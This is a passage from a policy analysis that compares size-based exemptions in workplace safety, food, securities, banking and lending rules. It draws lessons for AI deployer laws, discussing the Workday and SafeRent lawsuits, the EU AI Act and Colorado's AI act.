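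Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. Both methods need data on past injuries, and a regulator has little data for predicting injuries at firms that keep no records. This lack of data is worst for small farms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) counted 2.4 million cases in 2025 but excluded farms with fewer than 11 employees, so the farms that OSHA cannot inspect are also missing from the main official survey of injuries.

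### An exemption that a farm can lose

In the United States, the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 led to detailed rules on how farms grow and handle fruit and vegetables, including rules on irrigation water and workers' hygiene. A farm is exempt from most of these rules if its food sales averaged less than $500,000 a year over the previous three years, adjusted for inflation, and it sold more food, by value, to "qualified end-users" than to everyone else. Qualified end-users are consumers, plus restaurants and shops in the same state as the farm or within 275 miles of it.

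An exempt farm must display its name and full business address on the label or where it sells the food, and keep records that prove it qualifies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the exemption if it links the farm to an outbreak, or if conditions on the farm make withdrawal necessary to prevent one. The FDA must first give the farm a chance to respond, and can later reinstate the exemption. The rules don't apply at all to farms that sell $25,000 or less of produce a year, a threshold that is adjusted for inflation.

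The conditions are meant to replace some of the protection that the exemption removes. A customer who falls ill after eating a local farm's spinach knows where it came from, and the farmer depends on the goodwill of people nearby. This kind of accountability probably works better for food than it would for screening software, because illness is noticeable and the victims are paying customers. But an outbreak from a very small farm may affect too few people for anyone to trace it.

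An AI law could copy this structure. A small letting agent might be exempt from writing an impact assessment only if it told every applicant which screening tool it used and who made it. The regulator could withdraw the exemption if complaints revealed a serious problem. Unlike an unconditional exemption, this would give the agent something to lose by using the tool carelessly.

### Livestock farms just below the line

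Water-pollution rules for livestock count animals instead of workers. Federal rules under the Clean Water Act classify a farm as a large operation, subject to the strictest requirements, if it has at least 1,000 beef cattle or 2,500 pigs weighing 55 pounds or more. The number of animals is a better measure of harm than the number of workers, because manure pollutes the water and a highly automated farm can keep thousands of pigs with very few staff.

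Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, found in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011) that some livestock farms still kept themselves just small enough to escape the stricter rules, much as French firms stay at 49 employees. Lawmakers should expect the same of a threshold based on an AI deployer's decisions.

The consequences depend on where the extra business goes. If a farmer stops at 2,499 pigs and a neighbour raises the rest, the same amount of manure may reach the same river from two lightly regulated farms. The rules partly prevent this by treating adjoining farms with the same owner as one. They can also cover a medium-sized farm that discharges waste directly into a river, such as through a pipe. An AI law with a threshold would need similar provisions to stop a landlord from splitting 4,000 flats among several companies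 that all use the same ranking tool.

### What applies to AI deployers

If small workplaces are dangerous mainly because they lack specialists, time and a long enough record to learn from, ending their exemption would not make them safe. The same is probably true of small AI deployers. If no one at a letting agency understands its ranking tool, a law requiring an assessment won't change that. Research on inspections also suggests that a rule without penalties may change very little.

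The possible benefit of having the owner on site probably doesn't carry over to AI. An owner who works beside eight employees every day has personal reasons not to injure them, but has never met most of the applicants the tool rejects. OSHA counts employees across the whole firm, and that seems right for AI too. A letting chain's head office usually chooses the software, so a branch with eight staff should not count as a small deployer.

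Safety law also relies on workers to report problems at exempt firms. Workers know when they've been hurt, and a current employee's complaint can bring an inspector even to a small firm in a low-hazard industry. A rejected tenant often doesn't know they've been harmed, so lawmakers who want complaints to replace planned inspections have to keep the duty to notify applicants for every deployer, however small.

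Lawmakers could also copy the injury survey. A regulator could require detailed records from a few hundred small deployers chosen at random each year, rather than from all of them permanently. Those chosen would record how often they used a tool, how many people it scored and how many refusals they later reversed. Most small firms would have nothing to do in a given year, but lawmakers would learn whether exempt firms were causing harm. The regulator would have to check the answers, because small firms seem to report injuries poorly.

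## What happened when financial regulation exempted smaller firms?

In the United States, exempting smaller companies from an outside check on their accounting saved them money, but some deliberately stayed below the threshold, and one estimate puts the exemption's cost at nearly twice the saving. Raising the threshold for strict bank supervision gave Silicon Valley Bank lighter rules before it failed in 2023, though the stricter rules might not have saved it. In mortgage lending, an exemption for lenders that made few loans removed many lenders, but only a small share of loans, from the data used to look for discrimination.

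### The $75 million line for company audits

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls every year. These controls are the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Larger companies must also have their outside auditor test the controls and report on the managers' assessment, a requirement called auditor attestation.

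A company's public float determines whether it needs an attestation. Float is the market value of the shares held by outsiders, rather than by directors and others who control the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a float below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Managers of exempt companies must still assess the controls themselves.

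Peter Iliev, in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), compared companies just above and just below the float threshold in 2004, when the larger ones first had to comply. Companies so close in size should be similar in most other ways. Some had kept their float down to avoid the rule, so Iliev corrected for this using their float in 2002, before they could have reacted. Audit fees roughly doubled at the small companies that had to comply. Their reported earnings became more conservative, which benefits investors if managers had been overstating them. But the market value of these companies fell, so investors apparently thought the rule cost them more than it was worth.

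Iliev measured costs in the most expensive year, when auditors who understood the new rule were scarce and regulators had not yet replaced the first auditing standard with the less demanding one they adopted in 2007. More recent costs look lower. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had also risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies prepared early.

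The exemption has costs too. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that earnings were $719 million lower at exempt companies that misreported their weak controls and so didn't fix them. The savings figure leaves out the time of managers and staff, and the earnings figure depends on an estimate of how many companies had problems they didn't report. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the exemption, at least for companies of this kind. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review by Coates and Srinivasan, found the research on the whole Act's net effect on society inconclusive.

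Shareholders bear both the audit fee and most of the cost of bad controls. Investors who distrust an exempt company can also offer less for its shares, and several studies GAO reviewed suggest that they do. A letting agent that skips an impact assessment keeps all the money it saves, while the harm falls on applicants, who have no price they can lower in response.

Few exempt companies volunteered, even under pressure from investors. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reports that only 435 of 6,285 exempt companies obtained an attestation in 2009, the peak year, and some of them probably expected to be required to do so soon anyway. A voluntary scheme for AI deployers would presumably attract even fewer.

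### Do exempt companies make more mistakes?

A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts must issue a corrected version, called a restatement. From 2005 to 2011, exempt companies made up an average of 60% of the companies GAO studied and almost 64% of those that restated, so they were roughly a fifth more likely to restate than companies with an attestation.

By 2014, Congress had also exempted "emerging growth companies", mostly newly listed firms, for up to five years. GAO's later report reproduces SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 that separate young companies from the rest.

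| Type of company | Auditor attestation | Average share restating each year |
|---|---|---|
| Float under $75 million | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million | Required | 2.7% |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | Exempt | 4.0% |

The smallest companies restated their financial statements slightly less often than the next group up, which had attestations. The high rate among emerging growth companies could come from the exemption or from their youth and fast growth.

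Restatements are an imperfect measure of accounting errors because they count only the errors someone finds. Auditors who test a company's controls have more chances to find errors, so companies exempt from that testing may look better than they are. SEC officials told GAO that the likelihood of detection could differ between exempt and non-exempt companies. The same doubt applies to the low injury rates at small workplaces.

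Attestation also misses many problems. One study that GAO reviewed looked at companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had criticised the company's controls during the period of the errors or the year before in only 34% of cases. In the rest, the auditor gave a favourable opinion and revised it once the problem was public. Mandatory outside audits of AI tools would probably miss problems in a similar way, especially while few auditors have much experience with these tools.

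### Companies that held their value down

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately kept their float below $75 million. They compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had already lost the exemption. At the time, a company could regain it only by keeping both its revenue and its float below $25 million for two years, so the larger companies had little reason to care about the $75 million threshold. They also compared both groups with their counterparts in 1999 to 2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

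After the Act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold a year later, relative to the comparison group. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measures float on the last day of a company's second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, the exempt companies published more bad news and reported lower earnings, although managers usually want to show investors the opposite.

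Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies kept their public float below $75 million, using about 161,000 annual figures from 1993 to 2015. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did not cluster unusually below that threshold. From 2003 onwards, the data contained 257 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 a smooth distribution would predict, an excess of 19%. Many of them were at $69 million to $71 million. Companies can't fully control their share price on the day float is measured, so cautious ones leave a margin below the threshold.

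Dharmapala inferred from the size of this cluster that companies near the threshold expected the rule to cost them a net $4 million to $6 million over the following years. Another explanation is that managers may avoid auditors because close scrutiny threatens their own perks. The cluster remained after Dharmapala excluded the companies where that motive seemed strongest, though this doesn't rule it out at the remaining companies.

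An AI rule would be easier to evade if it also measured firms on one day. A letting agent could postpone a batch of applications until after that day, but hiding a year's worth of applicants would be much harder.

### From $75 million to $2 billion

The threshold for company audits has only moved toward exempting more companies. Float depends on what investors expect, so a company that is still testing its first drug can have a large float and almost no sales. In 2020 the SEC therefore exempted companies with a float below $700 million if their annual revenue was under $100 million. Under the proposal, these companies would still have to maintain and assess their own controls (SEC 2019). One biotechnology company told the SEC that it would save about $1 million in 2020 and spend it on research.

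The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal published in May, would go much further. It would require an attestation only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of public reporting. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a law firm's summary, reports the SEC's estimate that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, puts the number of newly exempt companies at about 1,600, or 58% of those that now have attestations. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October.

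The SEC points out that the affected companies make up only about 6% of the total market float. Georgiev replies that this is the wrong measure, because disclosure law protects the investors in each company, not the market as a whole. The same disagreement applies to a 50-staff threshold for AI deployers, which covers a much larger share of workers than of firms.

The five-year condition would exempt even some very large companies. GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric in 2024, has about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion. It already obtains an attestation, but under the proposal it could stop until it had five years of reports in its own name. If an AI law exempted new firms, a large landlord could similarly gain an exemption by moving its lettings to a new company. The SEC also accepts that some companies may try to stay below $2 billion.

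### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to pass stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn, and hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a wave of withdrawals. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could keep some of the rules for banks with $100 billion or more, but in 2019 it relaxed many of them.

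Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States. It could easily afford lawyers and risk specialists, so the usual argument about fixed costs hardly applies to it. The case helps explain how thresholds work, but it offers very little evidence about how a letting agency would cope with an assessment.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies, whose deposits grew quickly in 2020 and 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

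In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers for failing to control its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", according to the ABA Banking Journal, but also said the lighter rules had impeded effective supervision.

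The review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), found that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short by February 2023. The bank would have had to act on this shortfall. But government bonds count towards the requirement, so a bank could have met it and still lost heavily when interest rates rose.

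Others deny that the 2018 law was a main cause. American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*. Higher rates explain the timing well, but they rose for every bank and most survived. Davis Polk, a law firm, argues more persuasively that the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who investigated separately, did not blame the lighter rules for weak supervision, except during the period when Silicon Valley Bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

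Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Supervisors were therefore still treating it as a mid-sized bank when it took on much of the risk that later caused it to fail. The EU's general definition of a small firm also has a two-year grace period, and a deployer that sells online could grow faster than the bank did.

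The higher threshold probably contributed to the failure without being its main cause. Supervisors had noticed several of the problems but did too little about them, and more rules might not have changed that.

### How banks below the line failed together

Two other large banks failed within weeks. Regulators closed Signature Bank on 12 March and First Republic on 1 May. Each of the three banks had less than $250 billion in assets, but together they had more than $500 billion.

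Banks can fail together because they own the same kinds of assets. Suppose a bank has capital worth 8% of its assets and keeps 40% of its assets in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. If market rates rise to 4%, each $100 bond is worth only about $80. The bank has lost a fifth of 40%, or 8% of its assets, which is all of its capital. The loss stays on paper if the bank can hold the bonds to maturity, but it becomes real if depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell.

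This calculation does not depend on the size of the bank. Ten banks with $25 billion each and the same mix of assets would lose as much as one bank with $250 billion, though each would be far below the general threshold for strict supervision. Depositors make the problem worse, because customers who see one bank fail start withdrawing money from similar banks. In March 2023 the government protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the usual insurance limit, because it feared that the panic would spread. The 2018 law had placed both banks below the general threshold, but the government had to treat them as a danger to the whole system.

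A threshold based on each firm's size works badly when many firms share a risk, whether because they hold the same bonds or because they use the same ranking tool and so make the same mistakes. Wrongful refusals by many letting agents can easily go unnoticed, unlike a bank run.

Banks also cluster below regulatory thresholds. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao estimated the cost of the rules that apply above the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds Congress set in 2010, using the distortion in the distribution of bank sizes. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask business owners what AI rules would cost them. How much a firm will give up to avoid a rule is better evidence of the rule's cost than what the firm tells a trade association, but that evidence is available only after the rule exists.

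### Mortgage data and the number of loans

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires American lenders to report their mortgage applications to the government, including the applicant's race, sex and income and whether they approved the loan. Regulators and researchers use these records to look for discrimination. Lenders below certain thresholds don't have to report, and one of the main thresholds is the number of mortgages they make.

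The 2018 law that raised the threshold for banks also partly exempted some lenders from reporting mortgage data. Banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year can generally leave out 26 of the 48 items in each record. These include the applicant's credit score and debts, the reasons for a refusal, and the result from any automated underwriting system, which is software that assesses whether a loan meets a lender's or investor's criteria. The remaining data can show that a lender refuses Black applicants more often than white ones. But a regulator would need the missing credit scores and debts to tell whether the applicants had similar finances, and the software's result to tell whether the software or the loan officer produced the gap.

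The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2021 that this exemption had a minimal effect on the data available overall, because the lenders that used it made few of the country's mortgages. That finding is not reassuring about the small lenders themselves.

In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which runs the reporting system, raised the threshold for reporting ordinary mortgages from 25 loans a year to 100. This excused a large share of lenders, about 1,700 by the bureau's estimate. If each made fewer than 100 loans a year, together they made fewer than 170,000 of the several million mortgages made annually, so the change removed only a small share of loans from the system.

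How much the missing data matter depends on their use. The records of a lender that makes 80 mortgages a year are unlikely to reveal a moderate bias unless someone combines them with those of other small lenders nearby. The loss is probably greatest in rural areas, where small local banks make more of the loans, but a national percentage doesn't show this.

A federal court struck down the higher threshold in September 2022, returning it to 25 loans. The court found that the Bureau had exaggerated the savings, partly by counting costs that the 2018 exemption had already removed, and had not properly addressed objections about the lost data. Nobody seems to have shown that discrimination went undetected because of the change, but a researcher would need the missing records to show it.

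In 2010, Congress ordered similar reporting for small-business loans, including whether women or minorities own the business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took until 2023 to write the rule, which covered lenders that made at least 100 such loans in each of the two previous years. In November 2025, it proposed raising the threshold to 1,000 loans and starting reporting in January 2028.

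A threshold of 1,000 loans would exempt lenders whose own records could reveal bias. If a lender had 900 applicants in a year, a fifth of them from a minority group, and approved 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, its records for that year would have about a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant gap. A lender that makes 900 loans must have more than 900 applicants, so the chance would be higher.

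### Float, assets or decisions

The table compares the three measures and how well each would suit a law on AI deployers.

| Measure | What it tracks | How a firm can stay below | Fit with AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public float | The money outside investors have at risk | Pay out cash, buy back shares, publish bad news before the test date | Very poor: most letting agents, clinics and small lenders have no traded shares |
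| Total assets | Roughly, the losses a bank could cause if it failed | Grow more slowly, sell assets | Poor: a firm can judge thousands of people and own almost nothing |
| Number of loans | The people a lender serves | Make fewer loans, split the business | Good, if it counts everyone the firm assesses |

Float makes sense as the measure for a rule that protects investors, and assets make sense for a rule about bank failures. For a rule that protects applicants, the closest match is the number of decisions, and the lending rules show that regulators can use such a number.

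Thresholds based on past lending also avoid the problem that a firm can't predict how many people it will assess. A lender has to report this year only if it made at least 25 loans in each of the two previous years, so it knows its duties in advance.

The lending rules set their thresholds by the number of loans made, but an AI law should count the people assessed. A lender that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants makes only 20 mortgages, so it doesn't have to report any of the applications, even though a regulator would most want to see the refusals. Under an AI law, a letting agent that ranks 3,000 applicants for 150 flats should count as making 3,000 decisions.

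Basing the exemption on the previous two years also exempts firms that grow quickly or briefly fall below the limit. A new online lender could assess a million people before it had two years of lending to count, and an established lender that made only 24 mortgages in a single year would be exempt for the next two. An AI law could use only the previous year's figures and add a much higher limit that applies as soon as a firm reaches it.

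## Can duties on AI developers make up for exempt deployers?

Duties on developers can only partly make up for exempting deployers. They work well against faults that reach every customer of a tool, such as bias learned from its training data. They are much less effective against careless use by a particular firm, and they do almost nothing when a firm uses a general chatbot or runs a model on its own computer.

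The main argument for regulating developers is that one developer can supply many deployers. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, an American company that sells personnel systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If each had to test its hiring tool for bias, the smaller ones would have too few applicants to detect it. Workday could run one test across all of them, at a small cost per customer, and correct the tool for everyone at once.

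Regulators also have few staff. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for 2026–27 to implement the new AI act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Someone working two days a week can't check on thousands of letting agents, but could read the documents of a few dozen developers.

### Credit-reporting law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has divided duties between suppliers and users of consumer reports since the 1970s. Most of the work falls on the agencies that compile the reports, including tenant-screening companies. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the agency must investigate without charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

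A landlord that uses a report has much less to do. Its main duty, whatever its size, is to send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice, which tells her about the report and her right to dispute it. A one-page template is enough. (Employers must also get written permission before they order a report, and send the applicant a copy before they reject her.)

This arrangement helps the tenant whose landlord filed to evict her. If the entry leaves out the court's dismissal, she can dispute it as incomplete, and a correction will carry over to the agency's later reports, whichever landlord orders them. A property manager with 30 staff could not have made that correction for her. But under the act, she cannot stop an accurately recorded filing from counting against her in a score.

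The Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties on credit reporting agencies have not made credit reports reliable. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, four decades after the act took effect, found that about one person in five had an error in a credit report that an agency corrected after a dispute. About one in 20 had an error serious enough to make a loan or insurance more expensive.

The adverse-action notice is the most useful part of this model for AI law because it shows that even a law built around the supplier needed a small duty on every user. The agency that supplied the report doesn't know whether the landlord refused the applicant, so only the landlord can tell her that the report counted against her. Without the notice, she would not know where to send a dispute, and the agency's duty to investigate would help her little.

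### The EU AI Act

Article 16 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (developer) of a high-risk system to design it to meet standards on training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system, register the system, and fix faults that appear later. It must have the system assessed for compliance before sale, though providers of hiring tools generally do this assessment themselves. Another article requires the provider to collect data on how the system performs for its customers, which could reveal a bias that no single customer would notice.

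Providers carry most of the Act's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) attributes this to the view that companies further up the supply chain may be better placed to reduce harm.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition matters most to small firms. Suppose a recruitment agency with five staff buys a general text-analysis tool and sets it up to score job applicants. The agency may then have to meet every obligation in Article 16, including those on quality management and technical documentation.

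The tool's original developer stops being the provider for that use. The developer must normally give the agency the information and technical access it needs, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the agency with all of a provider's duties but without the developer's documents. The rule makes sense for a large company that rebuilds someone else's software, but it puts the heaviest duties on a five-person agency when that agency is the party least able to meet them. Few such agencies are likely to realise that they have become providers.

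Yew and colleagues also warn that developers may try to escape the Act by adding a person who nominally makes the decision, so that the software only advises. They rely on parallels from other fields because the Act was too new to have produced any cases. The argument seems weak for ranking tools, since the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations.

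### Workday

Lawsuits can also reach developers. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the plaintiff's main claims proceed. Federal anti-discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a software company can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding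 whom to hire.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A developer sells a tool that it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, but its customers don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. If developers were not liable as agents, then apparently nobody would be liable.

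The order also shows why a case against a developer can succeed where one against a small employer would fail. Lin treated the rejections from many employers as evidence of a common cause, whereas a single rejection would have shown almost nothing.

However, the laws cover only the agents of employers that meet their thresholds of 15 or 20 staff. On that wording, Workday could be liable for screening applicants to a firm with 300 staff but not to one with 12, even if the tool made the same mistake at both. Lin did not have to decide this. If other courts read the definition literally, the laws will exempt developers wherever they exempt the employer.

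In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she reasoned common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she later included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

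Workday has also argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice because it harms one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive notes, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks that order changed little. The question still matters for applicants elsewhere, because the same claim would probably fail in the regions those two courts cover. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

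By late September 2026 the applicants were asking to sue as a class, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

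Workday's latest arguments concern how much a developer controls. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the three features at issue, which two different companies built on different data. It also points out that applicants describe the same results from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

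These are one side's claims, but another of them would be a problem for any regulator that relied on developers to test for bias. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not contain it. A developer without age data could estimate age from graduation dates, but only roughly, and a legal duty to test would be hard to meet without better data.

### SafeRent

The case closest to the rejected tenant's ended in a settlement. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 for each applicant. In May 2022, two Black women with housing vouchers sued SafeRent and a property manager that used the score. The score relied heavily on credit history and eviction data but did not account for the vouchers, through which a public agency pays most of the rent.

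In July 2023, the court rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to a screening company. It let the discrimination claims proceed but dismissed the claims under Massachusetts consumer protection law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent then settled, agreeing to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for applicants. For at least five years, it may not give landlords a score or an approve-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the scoring model.

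The court approved the settlement in November 2024, so most of these terms should last until about late 2029. The Clearinghouse had found no further developments by May 2025. A single agreement with the developer changed what many landlords received, including any that were too small to be worth suing.

The case leaves the main legal questions open. SafeRent admitted no fault, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, and the court never ruled on whether the score was discriminatory. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) grouped the applicants into classes only for the settlement. The 2023 ruling may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

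The settlement also depends on landlords. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that customers who request a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher. A letting agent who ticks the box without asking would defeat this protection.

Future cases of this kind will depend mostly on private claimants, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law to stop using disparate-impact claims. Private lawsuits are slow, and Mobley's is in its fourth year. They also need lawyers willing to take on a large company.

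### Colorado's developers

From 1 January 2027, developers in Colorado must give deployers a description of a tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, and the categories of data used to train it. They must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, supply the information deployers need for their notices to applicants, and report material updates.

This will help a property manager that currently receives only a traffic-light rating. But unlike the EU's rules, the act doesn't require the developer to test anything. The developer has to disclose "known" limitations, so a developer that has never looked for bias may have no known bias to disclose. The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care for both deployers and developers.

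In lawsuits under Colorado's discrimination laws, the act also requires the court to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their share of the fault. Suppose a tool wrongly marks down an applicant because of her race and a letting agent relies on the result without checking it. If the damages are $50,000 and the court finds the developer 80% at fault, the developer owes $40,000 and the agent $10,000. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the whole sum from either party. If the agent has gone out of business, the applicant may therefore receive only $40,000, unless other Colorado law lets her collect the rest from the developer.

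Software contracts often contain indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. The act voids such a clause if it would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This protects small deployers, which usually have to accept a developer's standard terms. Without this rule, the letting agent could owe the developer's $40,000 as well as its own $10,000.

Under these rules, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) describes this limit as a shield against liability for "off-label" uses. The ban on indemnity clauses has a matching exception, so a clause that makes the deployer pay can still be valid if the deployer uses a tool off-label and the developer has met its documentation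 duties.

### A 12-person firm and a chatbot

Suppose a plumbing firm in Denver with 12 staff advertises for an office manager and receives 80 CVs. The owner pastes them into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. The owner then interviews the top five, and an applicant in 40th place hears nothing more.

Hiring is clearly a consequential decision, and the ranking clearly materially influenced it, because it determined who got an interview. If the owner had asked only for a short summary of each CV and then read all 80, the act probably would not apply. It excludes tools that summarise information for a human without producing a score, ranking or recommendation.

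It is less clear whether the chatbot counts as automated decision-making technology. The act excludes a general chatbot only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or "intended" it for a consequential decision and its usage policy prohibits using its output in such a decision.

The owner did intend that use. The act refers to what "a person" intended, which seems broad enough to include the owner, in which case the exclusion fails. If a court took the phrase to mean only the developer or seller, the first condition could be met. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering systems used "solely" to provide information or content that doesn't decide anything. Under that description the exclusion wouldn't cover the owner's ranking, but the word "solely" doesn't appear in that part of the act.

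The usage policy may matter just as much. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. Customers could still use a chatbot's answer in such a decision, and an owner who looks over the ranking could say that a human reviewed it. A chatbot with that policy would probably fail the second condition. The developer could fix this by adding a stricter sentence to the policy, and the act doesn't expressly require the developer to enforce it.

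The developer's position is much clearer than the firm's. Even if the chatbot counts as covered technology, its developer owes the firm no documentation, because that duty applies only to tools marketed, configured, sold or licensed for consequential decisions. This would still be true if the developer learned that customers rank CVs with the chatbot, unless that use matched the intended and contracted uses.

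| Reading of the exclusion | The plumbing firm owes | The chatbot's developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is outside the act | Nothing under the act | Nothing under the act |
| The chatbot is covered | Notice, explanation, records, human review where commercially reasonable | No documentation for this use |

If the chatbot is covered, the firm will struggle to meet its own duties. A reviewer needs enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The owner can ask the chatbot why it ranked someone 40th, but its answer may not describe what produced that ranking.

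The applicant can still sue the firm under Colorado's discrimination law, though the firm is too small for most federal claims. The chatbot's developer is probably not liable under the new act, because it did not intend the chatbot for this use. If the terms of use include an indemnity clause, the firm may have to cover the developer's losses.

Colorado's attorney general is writing rules that must cover explanations and human review, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. A general power to clarify the act could extend to the chatbot exclusion. If the rules don't clarify the exclusion, a court will have to interpret it. That could take years, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties and applicants can't bring a test case.

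### Models that a firm runs itself

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the models. If the plumbing firm ranked its CVs with an open-weight model on an office computer, the developer would have no usage records and could not cut off the firm's access or correct its copy of the model.

Under Colorado's act, a firm that builds a tool only for internal use, like the plumbing firm, doesn't count as a developer. The company that published the model probably doesn't either, unless it designed or promoted the model for the kind of decision the tool is used for. If neither counts, the plumbing firm is a deployer whose tool has no developer under the act.

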